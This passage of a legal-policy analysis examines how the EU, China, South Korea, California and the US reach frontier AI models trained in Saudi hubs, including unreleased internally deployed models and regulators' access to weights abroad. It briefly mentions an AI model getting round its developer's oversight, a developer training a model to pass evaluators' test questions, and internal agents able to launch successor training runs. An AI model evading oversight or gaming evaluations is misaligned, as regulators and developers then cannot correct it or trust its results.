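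Under regulations from 2001, China also requires companies to get a licence before transferring restricted technologies out of the country. In August 2020, when the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technologies including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation to the restricted list. The additions did not name large language models, but a company whose model includes a listed technology could need a licence to transfer the model abroad.

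Whether training abroad counts as a transfer is less clear. The regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A Beijing developer that uploads its code to rented servers in Riyadh, keeps control of it and takes the weights home has arguably transferred nothing. If it sends the code to a Saudi partner that will help develop the model, it has made a transfer and would have to check the list.

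The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to strengthening ethical rules and risk monitoring. The article does not require developers to file anything, and the law's ordinary duties apply to networks in China, so a company renting chips in Riyadh has no new duty under the article.

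Two other changes could matter more. The law's highest fines rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which affects providers of public AI services because the Interim Measures rely on the law for some of their penalties. The clause on foreign conduct, which used to cover attacks on critical infrastructure, now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can freeze the assets of those responsible. The clause could apply to a developer that trained a model to break into Chinese systems and then used it, but an ordinary training run does not endanger anyone's network.

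### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its obligations concern high-performance AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive uses, and transparency about generative AI. The EU's duties for the most capable AI models had applied since August 2025, which casts doubt on the report in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) that South Korea was the first country to set safety requirements for such models.

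South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the American law firm ZwillGen, says that the Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems "may affect users in Korea". Read literally, this could include a Saudi recruitment company that uses a model in Riyadh to rank applicants living in Seoul, even if nobody has sold the model in Korea.

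Korean courts have narrowed similar wording before. The country's competition law also applies to foreign conduct that affects the domestic market. In a 2014 case about airlines that had fixed air-cargo surcharges, the Supreme Court limited the law to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. If the courts read the AI Basic Act the same way, a few Koreans using a Gulf chatbot would probably not be enough to bring it under the Act. The Act would probably still apply to the recruitment company, since its effect on the applicants is direct and it knows where they live.

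A Korean developer that trains abroad can also be a hard case. If a Seoul company trains in Riyadh and sells at home, the Act applies. If it sells only to Gulf customers, Korean users are unaffected, but the science ministry could still argue that the Act covers it as a domestic company because it runs its AI business from Seoul, without relying on the clause on foreign conduct.

#### The safety duties

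Article 32 of the Act sets safety duties for high-performance AI, and the science ministry's decree and notices determine which systems they cover. The drafts combined a compute threshold, generally 10^26 operations, with further risk-based criteria (Baker Botts, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*). Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry decided in December 2025 to finalise the decree largely as drafted. The compute threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

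Companies above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, manage incidents and submit the results to the ministry. The lifecycle appears to include training. But ZwillGen reports that the Act defines an AI developer as a company that develops *and* provides AI, so a company that has not yet provided any may not qualify. If so, a company in Riyadh would have to report to the ministry on its training only once it supplied the model.

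A model can also be both high-performance and high-impact, for example if a hospital uses a frontier model for diagnosis. Such a system has to meet both sets of requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

#### The representative and the fines

A foreign company without an address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of several conditions. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, lists them:

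- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a breach.

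None of these conditions depends on the size of the model. A new, state-funded Gulf developer with no sales last year and half a million daily users in Korea could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have to submit safety reports to the ministry, but not have to appoint a representative in Korea. The EU's requirement to appoint a representative has no such revenue or user thresholds.

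*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Cooley, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, about $21,000, or roughly 0.02% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Its list of finable breaches includes failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order. The list does not include failing to assess risks, so the ministry could apparently fine a company for that only after the company disobeyed an order to comply. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is a much stronger sanction for a company with many Korean customers.

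Even these fines are on hold. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will also postpone investigations except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written before the Act took effect, quoted ministry documents saying the delay should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" and predicted that it would last several years. The one-year minimum would end on 22 January 2027, but the grace period could last longer.

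### Three tests for the same model

The EU, China and South Korea each regulate foreign-trained models that have a connection to their territory, but each requires a different connection. The answers below assume that a Saudi company trains the model at a hub in Riyadh.

| What happens to the model | EU: placed on the Union market? | China: service to the public? | South Korea: effect on the market or users? |
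|---|---|---|---|
| The developer licenses it to one local bank for its staff | Yes | No | Probably |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes | Unclear, but a company that offers the public a chatbot based on them is covered | Probably, once people in Korea use it |
| Local people can reach the chatbot, though the developer never aimed it at them | Arguable | Arguable, but the regulator can block it | Depends on how many use it and for what |
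| A Riyadh recruiter uses it to rank applicants who live there | Not by this use alone | No | Probably |

The European test is met when a model is first supplied in the Union, even to a single company, and the developer then has duties for the model as a whole. The Chinese test depends on whether there is a continuing service and who its users are. The Chinese measures have no compute threshold, so even a small public chatbot has to go through the filing. They don't cover a frontier model that only a bank's employees use.

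South Korea's test is the hardest to avoid because it doesn't require the developer to supply anyone in the country. A Riyadh developer can keep its model out of Europe with a clear exclusion in its licence, and out of the Chinese measures by turning away Chinese users. If it excludes Korea in its licence and turns away Korean users, another company may still use the model in a way that affects people there. The Korean Act would then apply to that company, and the developer would have to argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the effect.

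## Models that are never released

The EU, Chinese and South Korean rules mostly start to apply when a model, or something it produces, reaches people outside the company that trained it. If a developer trains a model in a data zone and lets only its own staff use it, laws differ on whether the developer has to assess the model's risks or tell anyone about them.

### Use inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internally deployed system does real work, such as writing software or analysing customer data, whereas staff are still building and testing a system in development. Limited release to chosen customers isn't internal deployment, so a Riyadh company that licenses its model to one Saudi bank has released it, even if the contract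 is secret.

In practice, development and internal deployment overlap. Anthropic reported that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, and that more of them adopted it over time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects this and similar cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release. The paper cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

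Developers may keep some models internal for much longer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*) produced by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that software can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians could read the manuscripts but could not test the model.

Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally that comply with any request. Developers may also let a model read the company's code, change experimental code and launch training runs. A model with those permissions could start its successor's training run in a Riyadh hub. Users, researchers and journalists tend to notice when a public model misbehaves, but they would not see an internal model do so.

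### The European dispute over internal use

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers internal deployment. A general-purpose model is essentially the trained parameters, while an AI system also includes the interface and tools through which people use them. Under Article 2(1), the Act covers a provider that places a system on the Union market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing them on the market.

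Pistillo, who first set out his argument in a memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds four ways in which the Act could cover an internal system:

| Provision | Whom it covers | How internal use could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), putting into service | Providers anywhere | The developer gives its staff in the Union access to the system |
| Article 2(1)(a), placing on the market | Providers anywhere | The developer makes the system available in the Union for use in its own business |
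| Article 2(1)(b) | Deployers (users) established or located in the Union | A Paris office uses the system |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Providers and deployers outside the Union | Someone in the Union uses the system's output |

The market argument is the weakest of these. Placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and Pistillo borrows a definition of that phrase from the EU's deforestation regulation, where it includes goods for a trader's own use. He concedes that this definition would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

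All four arguments concern systems, but the duties to test a frontier model and reduce its systemic risks belong to the provider of the model. Pistillo gets from the system to the model as follows:

1. Staff can do little with bare parameters, so the developer connects the model to an interface, company code and computing power.
2. The result is an AI system. The European Commission takes a similar view of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because an agent usually has an interface.
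3. The developer puts that system into service for its own use in the Union.
4. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Kwon and Casper also conclude that most internal general-purpose models in operational use would come under the Act this way.

The main argument against applying the EU AI Act's general-purpose model rules to unreleased models rests on Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer that never intends to release its model could claim that this exclusion never ends. Recital 97 is narrower, covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a company whose lawyers also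 used the model to review contracts would lose the exclusion.

The word "sole" appears in the recital but not in Article 3(63), so a developer could argue that a recital cannot narrow an exclusion in an article. It could object to the fourth step above on the same ground, because the rule that integration counts as placing on the market is also only in the recital. Pistillo's reading makes better sense of the Act as a whole, since it would be strange to regulate the internal system but ignore the model inside it. That reading could still fail if the Court of Justice prefers the wording of the articles.

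### The Commission's "internal processes"

Recital 97 also contains an exception under which the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. However, the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

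The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, combines the two sentences and treats the exception as unavailable to any model with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. The example doesn't mention systemic risk.

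The difference matters for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations that only drafts a company's internal memos. The 2024 answer suggests that the Act covers such a model if the company has put it into service, but the 2025 example doesn't suggest this. The word "always" is better read as removing an exception than as creating a connection with Europe.

The 2025 example could also close the distillation gap described earlier, in which a company keeps a very large model in Riyadh and sells Europeans a smaller one trained to imitate it. The Commission could argue that the large model was essential to a product on the Union market, because the small model would not exist without it. The developer would answer that it has supplied nobody in Europe with the large model, and that using a model to make a product is different from providing that model.

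It is harder to judge whether ordinary research help is "essential." If a company's internal agent wrote half the code for a chatbot sold in Germany, the company's staff could probably have written the same code more slowly. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

### The two research exclusions

A developer could also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific ...". Developers of unreleased models will naturally say they use them for research.

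Pistillo thinks the exclusion is narrow because recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented" research. He distinguishes the two kinds by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research normally involves less than a tonne of a substance a year and product-oriented research serves to develop a product or process. Scale and purpose would therefore matter for AI too. A small model that researchers train to behave deceptively, in order to study deception, would be scientific research. An agent that finds ways to use chips more efficiently in a company's next training run would be product-oriented, and the Act could cover it.

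He also points out problems with the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is a huge project that isn't meant to lead to a product, so size alone is a poor test. The EU's data protection law doesn't mention scale when it describes scientific research. Purpose is unreliable too, because a general finding about how models learn may be used in a commercial model a year later.

Whether the exclusion covers OpenAI's mathematics model would probably depend on the words "specifically developed". A company that trained a model only to prove theorems could have a good claim to the exclusion, but a general model that proves theorems and later writes commercial software would not qualify.

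Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. For a model like Claude Opus 4.6, whose developer used early snapshots for work, that period could end before training does.

It is less clear how much of a training run the exclusion covers. An earlier version of Apollo Research's summary of the memorandum listed pre-training and post-training among the activities outside the Act, but the later version gives only experimentation and planning as examples. The narrower wording fits better with the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and a company may have to notify before that run. If internal use in the Union counts as placing on the market, a company planning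 such use would have the same reason to notify as one planning a sale.

### Staff in Paris, or no European staff

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in a Riyadh hub and never releases it. The company runs the model there as an agent that designs experiments for its next model.

If researchers in the company's Paris office log in and give the agent tasks, there is a strong case for applying the Act. The company has made the system available for its own use in the Union, the Paris office is a deployer there, and under recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market. The company could object that the computation happens in Saudi Arabia, and Pistillo accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled. But a public chatbot on foreign servers is also available in the Union, and it would be odd to treat staff access differently.

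Now suppose that only staff in Riyadh operate the agent, and they email its findings to colleagues in Paris, who use them. Pistillo gives almost this example for Article 2(1)(c), because the system's output is used in the Union. But that clause covers systems, not models, and the company would have put this system into service in Riyadh. The Act's definition of putting into service requires supply or own use in the Union, so recital 97 would not clearly place the model on the Union market.

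The company would then have duties only for the system. The Act's heavier duties for systems concern uses such as recruitment and medical devices, so few of them would apply to a research agent. The company would have avoided the duty to assess systemic risk by emailing the Paris team instead of giving it login access. If the Paris team was building a product that the company sells to others, the Commission could still argue that the agent's work was essential to that product.

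If the company has no European staff, Article 2(1)(b) doesn't apply, and neither does the own-use part of 2(1)(a). Even so, if it published the agent's mathematical proofs, then on a literal reading a mathematician in Lyon who built on one would be using the agent's output in the Union. But Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and a paper addressed to the whole world isn't obviously intended for Europe. Even if it were, 2(1)(c) would again cover only the system.

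The internal-processes example could still apply to a company with no European staff but many European customers. If the company used the unreleased model in Riyadh to decide which French users' accounts to close, that would affect the rights of people in the Union, so the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market. If the company had no European customers either, the Act would not apply.

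Even where the Act applies, the AI Office might learn little. Kwon and Casper note that developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For internal models, they expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. This seems inconsistent with their view that integration counts as placing on the market, since the detailed report would then seem to be due as well. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and could treat use by employees as safer than use by the public.

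### What California requires for internal use

SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it covers the San Francisco company for training the model and expressly regulates internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The company owes a transparency report only when it deploys a model to a third party, so it owes none on a model that only its employees use. If the company trained the model through a Saudi subsidiary and let the parent's staff use it, a court might have to decide whether the parent was a third party.

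A large developer's published framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*.

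Kwon and Casper criticise the law for not defining "extensively". A company could measure internal use by how many employees have access, how many hours the model runs or how much it relies on the results. If staff adopt a model gradually during training, there may be no single decision to review. The company writes its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures, so it could treat each week of fine-tuning as too minor to count, even though the changes add up.

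Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The duty to carry out assessments comes separately, from the developer's own framework, which the law requires it to follow.

| Document | Who can see it |
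|---|---|
| Framework, including the approach to internal use | Everyone, on the company's website, with some redactions |
| Transparency report | Everyone, but not due for a model that stays inside |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Incident reports | The office, which publishes an anonymised yearly overview from 2027 |

Companies may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments of internal models. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators dropped that requirement and made the summaries confidential. Californians can therefore read how a company says it handles internal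 models without learning that it has a particular model in Riyadh.

The office receives summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for checking the summaries' accuracy. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To prove a breach, the attorney general would probably need evidence from a whistleblower or records that may be in the Saudi hub.

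The reporting schedule is another weakness. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, a company that reports every three months could train a model, use it internally and release it between two summaries. The office would eventually receive a summary covering a model that is never released, but the model might have changed considerably since the assessment.

New York's RAISE Act contains nearly identical duties on internal use. As Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026, it also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. From registration, New York would learn who the developers are, but not which models they keep internal. The law would apply to the Riyadh agent only if the company developed or operated it at least partly in New York, for instance by having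 staff in Manhattan direct it.

### China and the US federal government

China's Interim Measures cover only services to the public, so a Beijing developer could train a model in Malaysia, bring the weights home and let thousands of its own engineers use them without filing anything. The same exclusion applies to a model trained and used in Beijing. The company would have to file when it put the model into a public chatbot, but by then it might have been using the model for a year to help build other models.

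The US federal government does not require developers to report internal models either, and its voluntary reviews begin when a developer prepares to release a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to provide code, training data and model weights on request, which could include those of an internal model. But its main enforcement tool is a ban on deploying models that break the rules, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban could miss models that are never released.

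Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with that design. Officials could demand the weights of a secret model in Riyadh only if they already knew which company had it, and they would usually learn that from a release, an accident or a whistleblower.

### Unreleased models with no safety duty

The clearest case is a state-owned Gulf company that trains a model in Riyadh with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to plan its own oil production. The company has no European staff or customers, and California law probably doesn't reach it. China's measures don't cover the model, and South Korea's Act applies only to AI that affects the Korean market or people in South Korea. The Saudi draft contains no AI safety rules. The company's chip licence may require it to guard the building, but no law considered here requires it to find out whether the model is dangerous.

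A Beijing company that lets only its own engineers use its offshore model is in the same position. Since November 2026, however, it has probably needed an American licence to rent enough chips to train such a model.

If a French company trained a model in Riyadh and only its Riyadh staff used it, the AI Act could still cover the company under Article 2(1)(b), as a deployer established in the Union. But because the use would take place in Saudi Arabia, the company would not clearly have put the system into service in the Union, and the model would not clearly count as placed on the Union market under recital 97. The company could therefore have duties for the system but none to assess the model's systemic risks.

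Some American companies are also only partly covered. California would require a San Francisco start-up with annual revenue below $500 million to report critical safety incidents from a model it trained in Riyadh, but would not require a framework or summaries, or fine the company for failing to report.

A large San Francisco company could train a model in Riyadh with 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. At the speed assumed for Humain's first cluster, this would take 58 days. SB 53 would not cover the model because it falls short of 10^26 operations. Even if the company's engineers used the model every day in California, neither SB 53 nor the EU's law would require a risk assessment, provided nobody in Europe used the model or its output and no European product depended on it. The company would still have to track the model's total computation,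 because its own later fine-tuning could add enough to bring the model under SB 53.

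## Can regulators get records and models out of a zone?

When a law covers a training run, the regulator needs evidence that the developer complied, and much of that evidence may be on servers in Riyadh. The regulator can order the company to hand over documents or open its model to testing, which requires only some power over the company. It can also try to send officials into the data centre, but that requires consent from Saudi Arabia and, for a private hub, from the guest country as well.

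### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission has exclusive competence to enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. A developer in a data zone therefore deals with one EU regulator, the Commission's AI Office, instead of 27 national ones. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026:

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
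| 91 | Request documents and other information | To assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary; for risk measures, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
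| 101 | Fine the provider | For an intentional or negligent breach |

An evaluation is the most intrusive of these steps short of taking a model off the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must include the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

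The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during testing. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider can't hinder the tests, and make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators did, since a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them.

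In context, "access to the infrastructure" requires the provider to open its systems to evaluators, who can log in from Brussels. It does not give them a right to enter the server hall. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a power to enter buildings, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* limits that power to certain AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own model, and to premises "located in the Union". Officials could use it to investigate a chatbot at a developer's Paris office, but not in Riyadh.

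### The requests of August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still calls technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice". Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, supports Mätzler's date of 24 August for the first formal requests.

For models, the August requests are better read as legally binding, as Mondaq describes them. Article 91 does not divide requests into voluntary and compulsory ones, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as finable conduct. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title seems to conflict with this reading because, in the Act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request.

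Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. The Commission has therefore already used the power against companies headquartered in the United States and China.

### Why Saudi consent is unnecessary

The AI Office can request documents from a developer in a Saudi hub without any EU official acting in Saudi Arabia. It can send the request to the developer's authorised representative in the Union. The developer's staff collect and send the files, and any penalty for refusing falls on the developer's European business. International law allows a state to make disclosure a condition of selling in its market.

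Remote evaluation is closer to the limit of what a regulator may do abroad, because an EU official would be operating a computer in Riyadh. Governments disagree about whether a foreign official who logs in to a server on their territory violates their sovereignty. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime allows police to reach stored data in another member country with the "lawful and voluntary consent" of someone entitled to disclose it. Saudi Arabia is not a party, and a developer that opens its system to avoid a large fine has hardly given voluntary consent.

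The Commission's best answer is that the developer controls the login and may give it to anyone, including a regulator. The two sides could also avoid the dispute by copying the model to servers in the Union and testing it there, since the procedural rules don't require an evaluation to take place where the developer trained or hosts the model.

### A provider with nothing in Europe

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A state-funded Gulf developer with no sales could therefore face at most €15 million, less than a fifth of the cost of a $100 million training run.

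Even that is hard to collect if the company has no European office or bank account. Member states' authorities enforce unpaid Commission fines under their own court procedures, which don't apply outside the Union. But a developer that charges customers in Germany has at least one asset there, the money those customers owe it. A German court could order them to pay that money to the Commission instead. Clearview AI had no such customers, and neither does a developer that gives its model away.

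Under its procedural rules, the European Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Once the fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and every attempt to enforce payment restarts that period, with no stated maximum. A developer that ignored a fine in 2027 could still have to pay it when it opened a Dublin office in 2031.

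*Article 93* also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a release by interim order, even before opening formal proceedings, if initial evidence suggests a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. These requests and orders all go to the provider, so a defiant provider could ignore them along with the fine.

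The Commission then has to work through other companies. The developer's representative in the Union must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties, and a foreign developer may not place a model on the market without a representative. European firms that built the model into their products would have to consider whether those products were still lawful. If the developer offered its own chatbot, the AI Office could use the powers in Article 75a, which are taken from EU product-safety law. These include requiring internet companies to block a website when there is a serious risk and nothing else works. The Commission could not recover weights that thousands of Europeans had already downloaded.

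It also has limited staff for such work. Before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An evaluation with full access to a frontier model would need several of those people, or outside experts whom the Commission trusts with confidential information.

### American orders for data abroad

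The United States faced the same question over emails. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's Microsoft account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in America but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. The government argued that Microsoft could fetch them from its US offices without anyone entering Ireland. Microsoft replied that the search would happen where the emails were, and that Congress had not authorised searches abroad.

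In 2016 an appeals court agreed with Microsoft that a US warrant could not reach emails stored in Ireland. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act a month later, which made the case moot. The act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", so an American cloud company running a data hall in Riyadh cannot withhold data it controls just because the servers are abroad.

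Training data and weights could fall within such an order. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, covers files a customer sends to a computing service and material the service makes by processing them. Weights fit that description reasonably well, although Congress wrote it in 1986 with very different services in mind.

A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for this covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have signed a data-access agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Saudi Arabia has not signed one, so a provider in Riyadh would have to rely on the older practice in which American judges weigh the two countries' interests, and the judge might still order disclosure.

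The main limit is the purpose of the request. To get the content of a customer's files, investigators usually need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a crime. A prosecutor investigating stolen trade secrets or smuggled chips could obtain one. A regulator generally could not get one just to find out whether a model was dangerous, and the penalties in SB 53 are civil.

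Officials can often demand records directly from an American developer instead of going through its cloud provider. Courts have long enforced such orders even when foreign secrecy law barred disclosure. In 1984, a federal appeals court upheld $1.8 million in penalties against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a Miami branch, for delays in producing records from its Caribbean branches. The Cayman Islands' bank secrecy law did not excuse the delays. A San Francisco developer that refused to bring its training logs back from a Saudi hub would have a weaker case than the bank did, because it is American and chose the hub itself.

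### Inspecting the chips

BIS, the American export-control agency, sends officers to foreign sites for end-use checks, to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that exported goods are where the licence says they should be. Some of these officers are posted to embassies and consulates. The checks need the host government's permission. In China, for example, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend.

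Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can place a company on its Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days, and can move it to the Entity List after another 60 days. It moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List this way that December. Because a company can be penalized even if it was willing to be inspected, Saudi Arabia has a reason to admit inspectors for as long as Humain wants more Nvidia chips.

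In a virtual hub, Saudi permission and the provider's cooperation would probably be enough. In a private hub, the guest country would also have to agree, because Saudi Arabia would have promised not to enter except in an emergency. A US inspector could then need a third government's approval to count American chips, so Washington would be wise to require that approval before it licenses the chips for export.

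In a successful check, the inspector can match serial numbers, look at the building's security and ask who the customers are. These findings could expose an unlicensed rental to a Chinese company, but they would not show what the customer trained or how it tested the resulting model.

### What immunity protects

In a private hub, immunity would keep Saudi police out and stop a Saudi court from ordering anyone to produce the data. But the bilateral agreement binds only Saudi Arabia and the guest country, so a court in another country, such as Belgium, could still order the contractor that trained the model to hand over its copy.

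Embassy papers have wider protection. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention makes a mission's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", and nearly every state has joined that treaty. If training records counted as a mission's archives, courts in most countries would have to respect that inviolability. A commercial hub operator cannot expect this protection, because its work serves none of a mission's functions. A guest government might argue that records it owns are protected as state papers, although its case would weaken once it began selling the model.

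An operator of an extended hub has even less protection. If the operator's agreement gives it immunity, an engineer who keeps the training logs might be able to refuse a Saudi summons, but would have no immunity under that agreement while on a business trip to Paris.

The draft's cooperation rule is the other barrier. For virtual hubs, Saudi authorities would help enforce the orders of the designated foreign state, which O'Connell specifies must be "final and executable". The draft does not promise this help to regulators from other states. If the designated state is the United States, the Commission would have no right to Saudi help in obtaining training records, even if the model is sold in Germany.

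The word "final" also limits the help that the designated state itself can get. Suppose an American court orders a developer to preserve the checkpoints of a model in training, and the developer appeals. An appeal can easily take longer than a two-month training run. By the time Saudi officials had a final order to enforce, the developer might have overwritten the checkpoints to save storage. Saudi authorities may also refuse to cooperate if disclosure threatens the kingdom's vital interests, which could matter if the model was built for a Saudi ministry.

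### Chinese law on stored data

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies data stored in China without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law has a matching rule for personal information. In serious cases, a company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can lose its business licence.

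Courts have not always accepted another country's law as an excuse for withholding records. In 2019, American prosecutors investigating a North Korean front company demanded records from three Chinese banks. The banks replied that Chinese law required the request to go through the two governments' legal assistance agreement. The judge found that this route had produced little and fined each bank $50,000 a day until it complied, and a federal appeals court upheld the order.

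European judges have so far been similarly unsympathetic. In April 2024 the Commission searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under EU rules on foreign subsidies, and asked for employees' emails held on servers in China. Nuctech's subsidiaries argued that complying would break Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend the demand, reasoning that companies could otherwise escape an inspection by storing their files abroad. An appeal failed in March 2025. Both decisions concerned urgent relief and left the final legal question open.

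### A model in a hub under Chinese law

Suppose a Beijing developer rents chips in a virtual hub in Riyadh under an American licence. Saudi Arabia has approved China as the designated state, so Chinese law governs the developer's content there. The developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model on the chips, then sells access to it in Germany through a representative in Dublin. After reports that criminals are using the model to break into hospital networks, the AI Office wants to test it, including a version without its safety filters.

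The Office consults the Board, and the Commission sends the representative a decision that specifies the access it wants and sets a deadline. The developer objects that the Saudi statute gives Chinese courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over the weights, but that clause does not bind the Commission.

The developer next relies on Article 36 of the Data Security Law, but that article applies only to data stored in China, and these weights are in Riyadh. The weights do count as data, since the law covers any electronic record of information, and the AI Office is probably a law enforcement body, because the Chinese term includes administrative regulators. Article 36 applies in the hub because China is the designated state, but its storage condition still has to be met. Similarly, if France were the designated state, the AI Act would apply in the hub but would still require a release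 in Europe. The developer would have a stronger objection if it had kept its only copy of the weights in Beijing.

Chinese officials might instead argue that a hub under Chinese jurisdiction should count as China under Article 36, or rely on another provision that makes people liable for handling data abroad in ways that harm China's national security. A Beijing developer would be unlikely to fight them in court. In practice it would ask them before complying with a regulator's request, which gives them an effective veto however Article 36 is worded.

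How serious the conflict becomes depends on what the AI Office asks for:

| Request | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Test the model through an API | Little, since only questions and answers leave the hub |
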